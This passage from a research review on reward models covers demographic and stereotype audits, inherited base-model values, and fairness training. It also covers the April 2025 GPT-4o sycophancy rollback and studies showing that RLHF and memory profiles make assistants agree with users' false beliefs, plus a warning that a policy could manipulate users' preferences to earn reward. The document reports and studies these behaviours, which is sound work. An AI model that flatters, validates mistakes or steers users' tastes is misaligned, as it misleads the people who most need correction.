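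Elle argues that the order of the groups matters more than the absolute figures, because preference training depends on how a reward model ranks answers. But the order of the groups doesn't determine how the model ranks answers. Two reward models could both be closer to younger workers' opinions than to older workers' and still give their highest scores to different answers, so policies trained on them could behave differently.

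### Stereotype tests

Unlike opinion surveys, BBQ has correct answers. Each item is a short scene involving two people from different groups, followed by a question such as which of them committed a crime. In half the items, the scene doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". In the other half, an extra sentence settles the question, sometimes in line with a stereotype and sometimes against it.

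Beaver never gave its highest score to "unknown". When Elle removed that option and kept the cases with a definite answer, Beaver was right 49.7% of the time when the correct answer fitted the stereotype and 40.4% of the time when it didn't. The gap is evidence of a stereotype, but Beaver's overall accuracy was 45%, worse than guessing, which suggests that it could hardly use the sentence that contained the answer. Across the seven models, accuracy was lower on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people.

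StereoSet, a second test, compares a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one unrelated to the context. Ultra and LLM-Blender tended to score the stereotyped sentence highest. Beaver, DeBERTa and Pythia 1B showed no clear tendency, but they also scored the unrelated sentence highest about as often as either of the other sentences. A weak model can look unbiased because it can't process the sentences well enough to detect the stereotype. Ultra, by contrast, was among the most accurate models on BBQ and still favoured stereotypes on StereoSet.

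### Describing a person in the prompt

The audit also tested whether an ordinary reward model becomes persona-conditioned if a developer simply adds a persona to its prompt. This would be by far the cheapest way to build one. Elle tried three kinds of prompt, covering 12 traits such as age, income, religion and political party:

- a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female"
- an instruction to answer as if the respondent belonged to the group
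- a survey question about the trait, followed by the group's answer.

Telling a model that the respondent belonged to a particular group, such as people over 65, made it match that group's answers less well in most cases. Elle reports almost no statistically significant effects, yet the paper's own tests find highly significant differences for all three kinds of prompt. The effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and the tests covered thousands of comparisons, enough to make even a trivial difference significant. Whether or not the effects count as significant, the prompts changed the scores a little but did not reliably move them towards the group's answers.

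The effect of prompting on stereotypes was no more reliable. Beaver and LLM-Blender became more likely to score stereotyped sentences above the alternatives, DeBERTa became less likely to, and the two Pythia models changed little.

Adding "I am over 65" to the prompt changes the shares only if it raises some answers' scores more than others. These models were trained without descriptions of the annotators, so their training did little to connect an age with a particular opinion. Ma and colleagues failed in a similar way when they added users' histories to the prompt, while Pitis and colleagues had more success by training a model to use context. Elle's experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a prompt alone, at least with models from this period, but not against training a reward model on personas.

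### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A survey covers only the questions its designers thought to ask. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a more exhaustive test. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its own vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000.

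Reward models with similar training produced very different rankings. For example, two models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

The search also found very low scores for words that refer to groups of people, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. Annotators may reject hateful answers to protect these groups, but such answers often name the groups, so a reward model could learn to penalise the names even in answers that aren't hateful.

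### Values that come from the base model

The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggested that a reward model keeps some tendencies of its base model, the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into two broad kinds of value. These are agency, which covers individual goals and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion, which covers relationships and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

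The researchers scored dictionary words with ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, using 54 versions of a question. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the scores depended on the question as well as the words.

Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

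Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst, which seems to reflect a preference for the words themselves more than for the values they describe.

To find where the difference began, the researchers examined the base models themselves. A result from the mathematics of RLHF lets them treat the difference between two language models as a reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

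π₀(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / β).

Any two language models imply a reward that would convert the first into the second. Up to a constant, it is β × log(π₂ / π₁). This log ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. If the first model gives a meaningless symbol a probability of one in a billion and the second gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is −6.9, although both models would almost never write the symbol. The researchers therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This reduces the symbol's score to almost nothing, while a word whose probability falls from 60% to 20% scores 0.4 × (−1.1) = −0.44.

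On this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model, and "Love" was close to the opposite extreme. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters. Developers had already tuned these models to follow instructions, so the difference could have come from earlier human feedback. But the researchers found the same split between agency and communion when they compared the word probabilities of the small models' untuned versions, so at least part of it dates from pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of general text.

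### Identical choices, different rewards

The released reward models differ in several ways at once, so the researchers also trained their own. They trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model in the same way on the same preference pairs. If only the annotators' choices mattered, the two reward models should have ended up with similar scores.

With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models' rankings was widest at the start of training and narrowed early on. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's rose for words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

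More data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. The researchers varied the number of pairs from another dataset between 13,000 and 106,000, and the two models came close together at roughly 100,000. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others did not close even with the most data. Two reward models from another team still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's behaviour, so the comparison overstates how persistent the gap would be under ordinary training.

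This can happen because the training loss penalises a reward model only for wrong gaps between the scores of answers that annotators compared. If no pair in the data bears on whether freedom matters more than love, every ordering of the two fits the annotators' choices equally well, and the base model's ordering remains. A reward can therefore encode values that no annotator supplied. These values still come from people in a sense, since people wrote most of the pretraining text and developers decided what to include, but nobody asked those writers to judge an assistant's answers.

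Conditioning on a persona probably doesn't remove the base model's influence. A user's past choices can correct the inherited values only on matters those choices give evidence about, and a new user may have made only a few. On everything else, the score depends on what the model learned from other annotators and from its base model. To limit this effect, developers could train the same persona-conditioned model from two different base models and look for questions on which the resulting models disagree.

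### Agreement with groups' own ratings

An audit can also use people's ratings of real chatbot answers. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, turned PRISM's ratings into preference pairs and measured how often each of nine reward models ranked a pair the same way the participant had. For each attribute, they reported the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

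| Attribute | Gap in agreement, lowest to highest of nine models | Participants in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 points | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 points | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 points | 8 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 points | 43 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 points | 20 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 points | 95 |

The largest gaps occur for attributes whose smallest groups are tiny. PRISM has three Sikh participants, five Hindus, six followers of folk religions and ten Buddhists. If a reward model agreed with everyone 60% of the time, and four small groups each supplied 140 independent pairs, the measured agreement for each group would have a standard error of about four points. The highest and lowest of the four would then differ by about eight points on average by chance. Pairs from the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gaps by location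 are better evidence because even the smallest location group has 43 people.

Lower agreement with a group also doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model fits that group's tastes less well. If the model matches the true preferences of each of two groups on 70% of pairs, but members of the first group pick the wrong answer 10% of the time and members of the second 25% of the time, measured agreement would be 66% for the first group and 60% for the second.

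Besides its experiments on base models, the study compares RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, which start from the same language model but were trained on different mixtures of preference data. The gap by location was 8.1 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.1 for Eurus-RM-7B, so preference data still matter, even though they don't determine everything.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to the views of particular groups. They prompted language models such as GPT-4o to imagine being a member of each group and answer controversial questions in up to 50 words. Among the religious categories, answers written as a non-religious person scored highest on average, at −6.33, compared with −6.94 for Christians, −7.08 for Muslims and −7.23 for Buddhists. Answers written as a non-binary person scored −6.02, below those written as a man or a woman.

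No member of any of these groups wrote or checked the answers. The scores measure how a reward model rates a language model's portrayal of a Muslim or a Buddhist, which may be a caricature. They could also reflect differences in wording. The researchers attribute the high scores for North American, European and Asian perspectives to who supplies preference data, but they had no annotator records to check this against.

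A second test, meant to confirm the result, used a separate collection of statements on civic topics from several countries. Reward scores also differed by country in this test, but Canada scored second lowest, even though North American perspectives had scored well in the main test. The statements also differed in content from country to country, so the scores provide little support for a general preference for some regions.

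### Training the gaps away

To reduce these disparities, Li and colleagues propose Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of answers that represent different groups and trains the reward model to score them equally:

loss = (1 − λ) × ( r(answer 1) − r(answer 2) )² + λ × (distance from the original parameters)².

The second term keeps the model close to its existing behavior. With λ = 1 the model doesn't change, and with λ = 0 it could achieve a perfect result by giving every answer the same score.

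| Measure | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in agreement between groups | 5.9 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points | 3.1 points |
| RewardBench, chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| RewardBench, safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

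The gaps shrank by more than 40%, but the Llama-based model lost between 5 and 11 points on each part of RewardBench, the general test of reward models. The researchers call this a slight compromise, but the loss seems larger than that. They also picked the λ that did best on the test data, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because a reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. The researchers say that agreement rose for groups the model had served badly and sometimes fell slightly for those it had served well, but part of the gain could come from making the model less decisive on divisive questions. FaRM also gives each answer one score for everybody, so unlike a persona-conditioned model it cannot suit two groups that want opposite things. It may be more suitable when an answer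 has to serve everyone and no group's view should have an advantage.

### Survey answers and chat answers

An assistant rarely answers a question about population change with "A somewhat bad thing". It is more likely to write several paragraphs, and reward models learn mostly from comparisons of such longer answers. A model could score "a very good thing" above "a very bad thing" and still give its highest score to a reply that takes neither side. No survey option matches such a reply, and Elle left out the options for declining to answer. One-word tests have the same weakness, although Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they used an automated search to build longer replies. Li and colleagues' test with PRISM ratings is closest to ordinary use because participants rated real answers to their own questions.

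Treating a distribution of scores as a set of opinions is also misleading. In the robot example, the model's 40% share for "probably happen" doesn't mean that the model is 40% confident in that view, or that a policy trained on it would give that answer 40% of the time. If the policy started with equal probabilities for the four answers, it would give that answer 40% of the time only if β, the strength of the penalty, were 1. With β = 0.1, it would give that answer 95% of the time. The same reward model can therefore produce an assistant whose answers vary much as a population's do, or one that nearly always takes the same position.

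## Reports from deployed assistants: user approval, personal settings and written rules

OpenAI has not released the reward models that train ChatGPT, so outside researchers cannot audit them directly, but the company described them in unusual detail after a failure. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared the day after the withdrawal began, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later.

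Sycophancy here means agreeing with or praising a user who should be corrected. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces it to the pursuit of human approval, which can lead a model to exploit evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

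A modest change in weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the correction leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points.

With 40% of the weight on thumbs, it trails by 0.2 points. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

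Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had also begun to use as a reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, then flattery raises both the training reward and the trial scores.

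The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

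OpenAI knows things about its training that outsiders can't find out, and it had little reason to invent a mistake. But its reports don't give rates of sycophancy before and after the update or compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so the explanation is the company's own judgement. The two accounts also differ slightly, with the first presenting thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models and the second presenting them as an additional signal introduced in this update. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took this to be the first use of thumbs ratings as a reward, and *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes him calling any use of thumbs-up data risky.

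### From approval to agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In a simplified version, every answer either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it, and all the answers of one kind get the same score. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(gap / β),

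where the gap is the lead that the reward gives to agreement and β is the penalty strength, as before. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time before training and the reward favours agreement by one point. With β = 1 it ends up agreeing 54% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 76%. If the reward favours correction instead, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues add that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely immune, because it almost never writes an answer that agrees with the user. This holds only under mild optimization pressure. A model that initially agrees once in a thousand times would agree about 96% of the time after training with a one-point reward advantage for agreeing and β = 0.1.

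The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from annotators' choices between them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, so a majority for agreement doesn't guarantee that the reward favours it. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, especially good one only 1% of the time. Annotators pick the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

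The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on these prompts and rarer on the others. Although the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, the exceptions are frequent enough to matter for an assistant that millions of people use.

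Evidence from human preference data is similarly mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three public datasets validated the user, then compared the answers people chose with those they rejected.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more validating | Equal | Chosen answer less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
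| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for validation is for answers to true claims, where agreeing is right. The worrying cases are false or unsupported claims, and on these the datasets differ. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the more validating answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the annotation task explains part of the difference. Chatbot Arena visitors rate answers to their own questions, while paid annotators for Community Alignment judged answers chosen to represent different values.

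That fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not. They haven't tested this. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts, so if the conjecture is right, the signal OpenAI added in April 2025 was the kind that makes the bias worst.

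### What conditioning on a persona would change

A persona-conditioned reward model trained on each user's own ratings would have the same weakness for every user. It could also distinguish users who reward flattery from those who reward candour.

Suppose 60% of users value agreement one point above correction, and the other 40% value correction one point above agreement. An aggregate model fitted to their pooled choices gives agreement a lead of about 0.19 points. If a system shows the higher-scoring of two answers, everyone gets the agreeing answer under the aggregate model, but only the 60% who prefer it get it under the conditioned model, so sycophancy goes down.

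Training a policy can have the opposite result. If the earlier model, which agrees 30% of the time, is trained with β = 0.5, the small aggregate gap raises its rate of agreement to 38% for everyone. The conditioned reward raises it to 76% for the first group and lowers it to 5% for the second, which averages 48%. Pooling had offset much of the first group's taste for agreement with the second group's dislike of it, and conditioning on the persona removes that offset. In both cases, sycophancy is concentrated on the people who reward it, who may be the people who most need to hear a correction.

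A persona can also extend the problem to neutral questions. If someone asks only whether a diet works, the question contains no opinion for an aggregate reward model to reward agreement with. A persona that describes the user as an enthusiast for the diet supplies one. Restricting the persona to length, tone, technical level and similar matters would avoid much of this, but responses would fit users less closely. How far an assistant should go along with a user who wants agreement is a separate, ethical question.

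### How assistants adapt to their users

Personal settings in current products mostly work by giving the assistant extra text. For example, ChatGPT's custom instructions, which already existed in April 2025, let users describe how they want it to behave. OpenAI said then that it was also building a choice of default personalities and a way for users to steer a conversation with real-time feedback, because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

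Memory requires less effort from the user. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep facts and preferences from earlier conversations. System prompts that people have extracted suggest that these products usually insert a list of memories at the start of each new conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Gemini can also use a person's search history and that Meta's AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

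All of these give the policy a persona in its prompt. A language model can adapt to such a description without a persona-conditioned reward model, so none of them shows that a company has trained one. OpenAI's two reports list user approval among the reward signals but describe no reward model that receives information about the individual user. They mention memory as one of the changes in the April update but don't say whether it affected the reward, the prompt or both.

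### Experiments with personalised assistants

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since tested for such an effect by giving assistants information about a user and counting how often the assistants agree when they shouldn't.

Jain and colleagues used real conversations from 38 students, who each sent GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history.

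| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

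The changes are estimates from a regression. For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. Only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, so the instruction may explain much of the increase. Some of the conversations' effect isn't personal, since unrelated synthetic chats of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

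Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more models, 14 in all, with tighter controls. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get an assistant to agree with a particular synthetic persona. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and coding lowered agreement slightly, so the increase depended on the profile fitting the user. When that long conversation came between the profile and the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no context.

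All 14 models moved in the same direction, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average change is far smaller than the largest changes in Jain and colleagues' study, but that study counted failures to blame a user in ten conflicts chosen because the user was at fault, whereas this one counted failures to challenge a wide range of claims.

Not every study finds that personalisation weakens a model's judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared answers from nine models with and without a randomly generated user persona. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons but accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27%, because the models used the user's traits to question the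 user's view of the situation. In conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, personas had no consistent effect on how much blame the models assigned.

Debates gave the opposite result. When a user said they strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 70% of comparisons. A longer test put one model through ten rounds of argument. A persona alone didn't make the model change sides more often, but rebuttals that drew on the persona's supposed experiences did.

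The personas may explain why Kelley and Riedl's result differs from Jain and colleagues' result on blame. Kelley and Riedl used random mixtures of age, income and personality, with no instruction about how to use them, while a memory profile records what a real person cares about. In another result that points this way, Jain and colleagues' participants rated how closely explanations of US policy matched their own political views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the person's politics. If that holds more widely, better inference of user preferences, which most of the methods in earlier sections aim for, will also make mirroring more effective.

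Memories can also mislead an assistant about facts. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the assistant a memory of a user's belief that pointed to the wrong answer, such as a recollection from school that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its share of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a related fault, in which an assistant confirms a memory it never stored.

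The median failure rate across 18 models was 97% on the sycophancy cases in *PersistBench*. Pulipaka and colleagues found those cases with an automated search that kept the combinations of memories and questions most likely to make models fail. The result shows that nearly all current models have this weakness, but it is very weak evidence of how often users run into it.

Removing the memory is a poor remedy, because people want an assistant to remember details such as a vegetarian diet. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a question calls for factual correction. The assistant would then have to recognise such questions, even when the user's mistake is only implied.

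### Written rules on whose wishes prevail

AI companies also write rules for how an assistant should weigh one person's wishes against another's. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Defaults of style and tone come last, so a user can change them. A persona mostly changes these defaults.

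Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude also gives the most trust to the company, then to the businesses that deploy it, then to users, though this order is not strict. A business may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider users' deeper goals and wellbeing, beyond their immediate requests, and avoid flattery. In both documents, a user's immediate approval is one consideration among several.

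A written rule has little effect if nobody checks whether the trained model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched its sycophantic April 2025 update.

Rules written to promote good values can also reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on grades from an LLM judge that followed such instructions. Across 20 values, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards its opposite. The researchers had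 picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 values picked at random, training towards a value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Two public consultations

Both companies have asked members of the public what the rules should say. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, merged similar ones, and trained a model on the resulting constitution.

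About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias on BBQ, a test of stereotyping, than the model trained on the staff's version, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. The two models had similar political leanings on OpinionQA. Because the organisers looked for agreement across groups, a principle that one group strongly wanted and another rejected was unlikely to be included.

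OpenAI said in its first report on the GPT-4o update that it was exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour. In August 2025 it published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people from several countries, who ranked answers to contentious prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with the Model Spec's guidance, reported that the two largely agreed, and revised the Spec on some of the points where they differed.

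The 2023 project trained a model and tested it against a comparison model, so its account includes a measured effect. The 2025 exercise changed a written document, and readers can check the new wording but not whether it changed ChatGPT's behavior. In each case, the company running the process chose the participants, the questions and the method of combining the replies, and OpenAI also decided which disagreements to act on. Both processes produced one set of rules for everyone, so participants could influence the defaults, but neither gave the assistant a way to predict what an individual participant would prefer.

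## Ethical arguments about whose preferences a reward should serve

Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted members of the public on how an assistant should behave, which assumes that the public should have a say. Alternatives are to let each user decide, favour whoever is worst off, or give preferences a smaller role. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that even if a system learns values from people's behaviour, someone has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to exclude people whose conduct is plainly unethical.

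### The individual user

Much of what an assistant writes affects only the person who asked for it, and that person usually knows more about what they want than a developer or an annotator. In these cases, respect for the user's autonomy and concern for their welfare both favour rewarding the answer that user would choose.

Gabriel gives three reasons not to defer entirely to people's choices. People sometimes want things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or too little concern for their own future. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how others should live. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

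An accurate persona can make the last problem worse. Suppose a pupil whose family expects her to leave school at 16 asks an assistant for career advice. She has tended to choose answers about local jobs because she has never thought of university as open to her. A persona-conditioned reward model that predicts her choices accurately will give a low score to an answer about scholarships.

Defenders of this position can reply that an assistant should serve informed preferences, the ones a user would have with full information and sound reasoning. On this view, the pupil should hear about the scholarships before anyone concludes that she doesn't want one. But a fully informed user may still want to hurt someone. Informed preferences are also harder to learn, since no preference pair records them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman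 and colleagues (2024) ask whether the power to "correct" people's feedback for their biases could be abused to remove feedback that is merely inconvenient.

Preferences can also change while someone uses the assistant. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system built to satisfy a person's current preferences may end up manipulating them. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a policy can earn more reward by moving the user towards the easier ones.

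Harm to other people is the easier problem. Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else, and a developer could apply the same limit to a personalised reward. This limit does not address self-harm or lowered expectations, where protecting a user may mean overriding what they chose.

### Everyone affected, under an openly chosen voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system affects, including people such as small children who would need a representative. Training on pooled preferences already applies a voting rule, the Borda count, usually by default, and Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly instead. They expect this to be fairer, to win wider acceptance, and to produce better answers on factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

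There is also a theoretical argument for adding up preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and then criticise. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person, and whoever decides for the group, has preferences consistent enough to represent as a utility function. He also assumed that the group prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone in it does. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person should imagine being equally likely to be anyone.

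With rankings instead of utilities, the main difficulty is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking without gaps or cycles, and set two further conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of other options.

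With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these demands are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows what this means in practice. Suppose 23 people rank three answers:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

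The same rankings of answers A, B and C can produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. Suppose A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins.

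Social choice theorists usually respond to Arrow's theorem by giving up his second condition. Anyone who trains an aggregate reward model has already given it up, because the model's ranking can change with the mix of answers that people compare. Another response is to collect ratings, which carry more information than rankings but bring back the problem of comparing one person's scale with another's. Collective choice is therefore still possible, but every rule gives something up, which seems to be a good reason for developers to say which rule they use and why.

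Conitzer and colleagues propose a design that gives personas an unusual job. Developers train a persona-conditioned reward model, draw N personas that represent everyone affected, and compute

shared reward(prompt, answer) = W( r(prompt, answer, persona 1), …, r(prompt, answer, persona N) ),

where W is the rule for combining ratings, such as the mean or the median. Nobody receives a personalised answer. The personas keep people's predicted ratings apart until W combines them, so that outsiders can inspect W and argue about it.

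The choice of aggregation rule W also affects whether people can gain by misreporting their ratings. Suppose three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, and the first wants the combined rating to be as close to 3 as possible. If W is the mean, the first person can lower the combined rating from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. If W is the median, the combined rating is 6 with either report.

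An open rule for combining preferences can still measure the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, and adding up their answers measures enjoyment correctly but ignores the writers. Advocates of social choice can accept changing the survey to ask everyone what the model ought to do, or changing the rule to give copyright holders a veto. But they then need a moral argument for the veto, because counting preferences can't justify it.

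*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes the task as finding fair principles for including the values people actually hold. This is close to the position Gabriel defends.

### The worst-off group

The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing a society's principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing one's place in it or one's beliefs. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of the idea would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Max-min training uses a version of this requirement as the objective for a reward.

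Developers don't have to choose between the plain average and the lowest score. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules in between, which combine people's utilities u as

welfare = ( average of u^(1 − α) )^(1 / (1 − α)),

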